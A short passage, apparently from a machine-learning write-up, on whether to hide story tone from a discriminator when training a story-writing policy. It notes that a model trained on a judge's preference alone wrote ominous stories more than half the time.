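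Hiding a feature from the discriminator also has a drawback. The story descriptions included tone, so the discriminator could penalise the policy for writing too many ominous stories. If the feature map had left out tone to avoid copying a human cliché, only the judge's preference would have influenced tone, and the model trained on that preference alone wrote ominous stories more than half the time.
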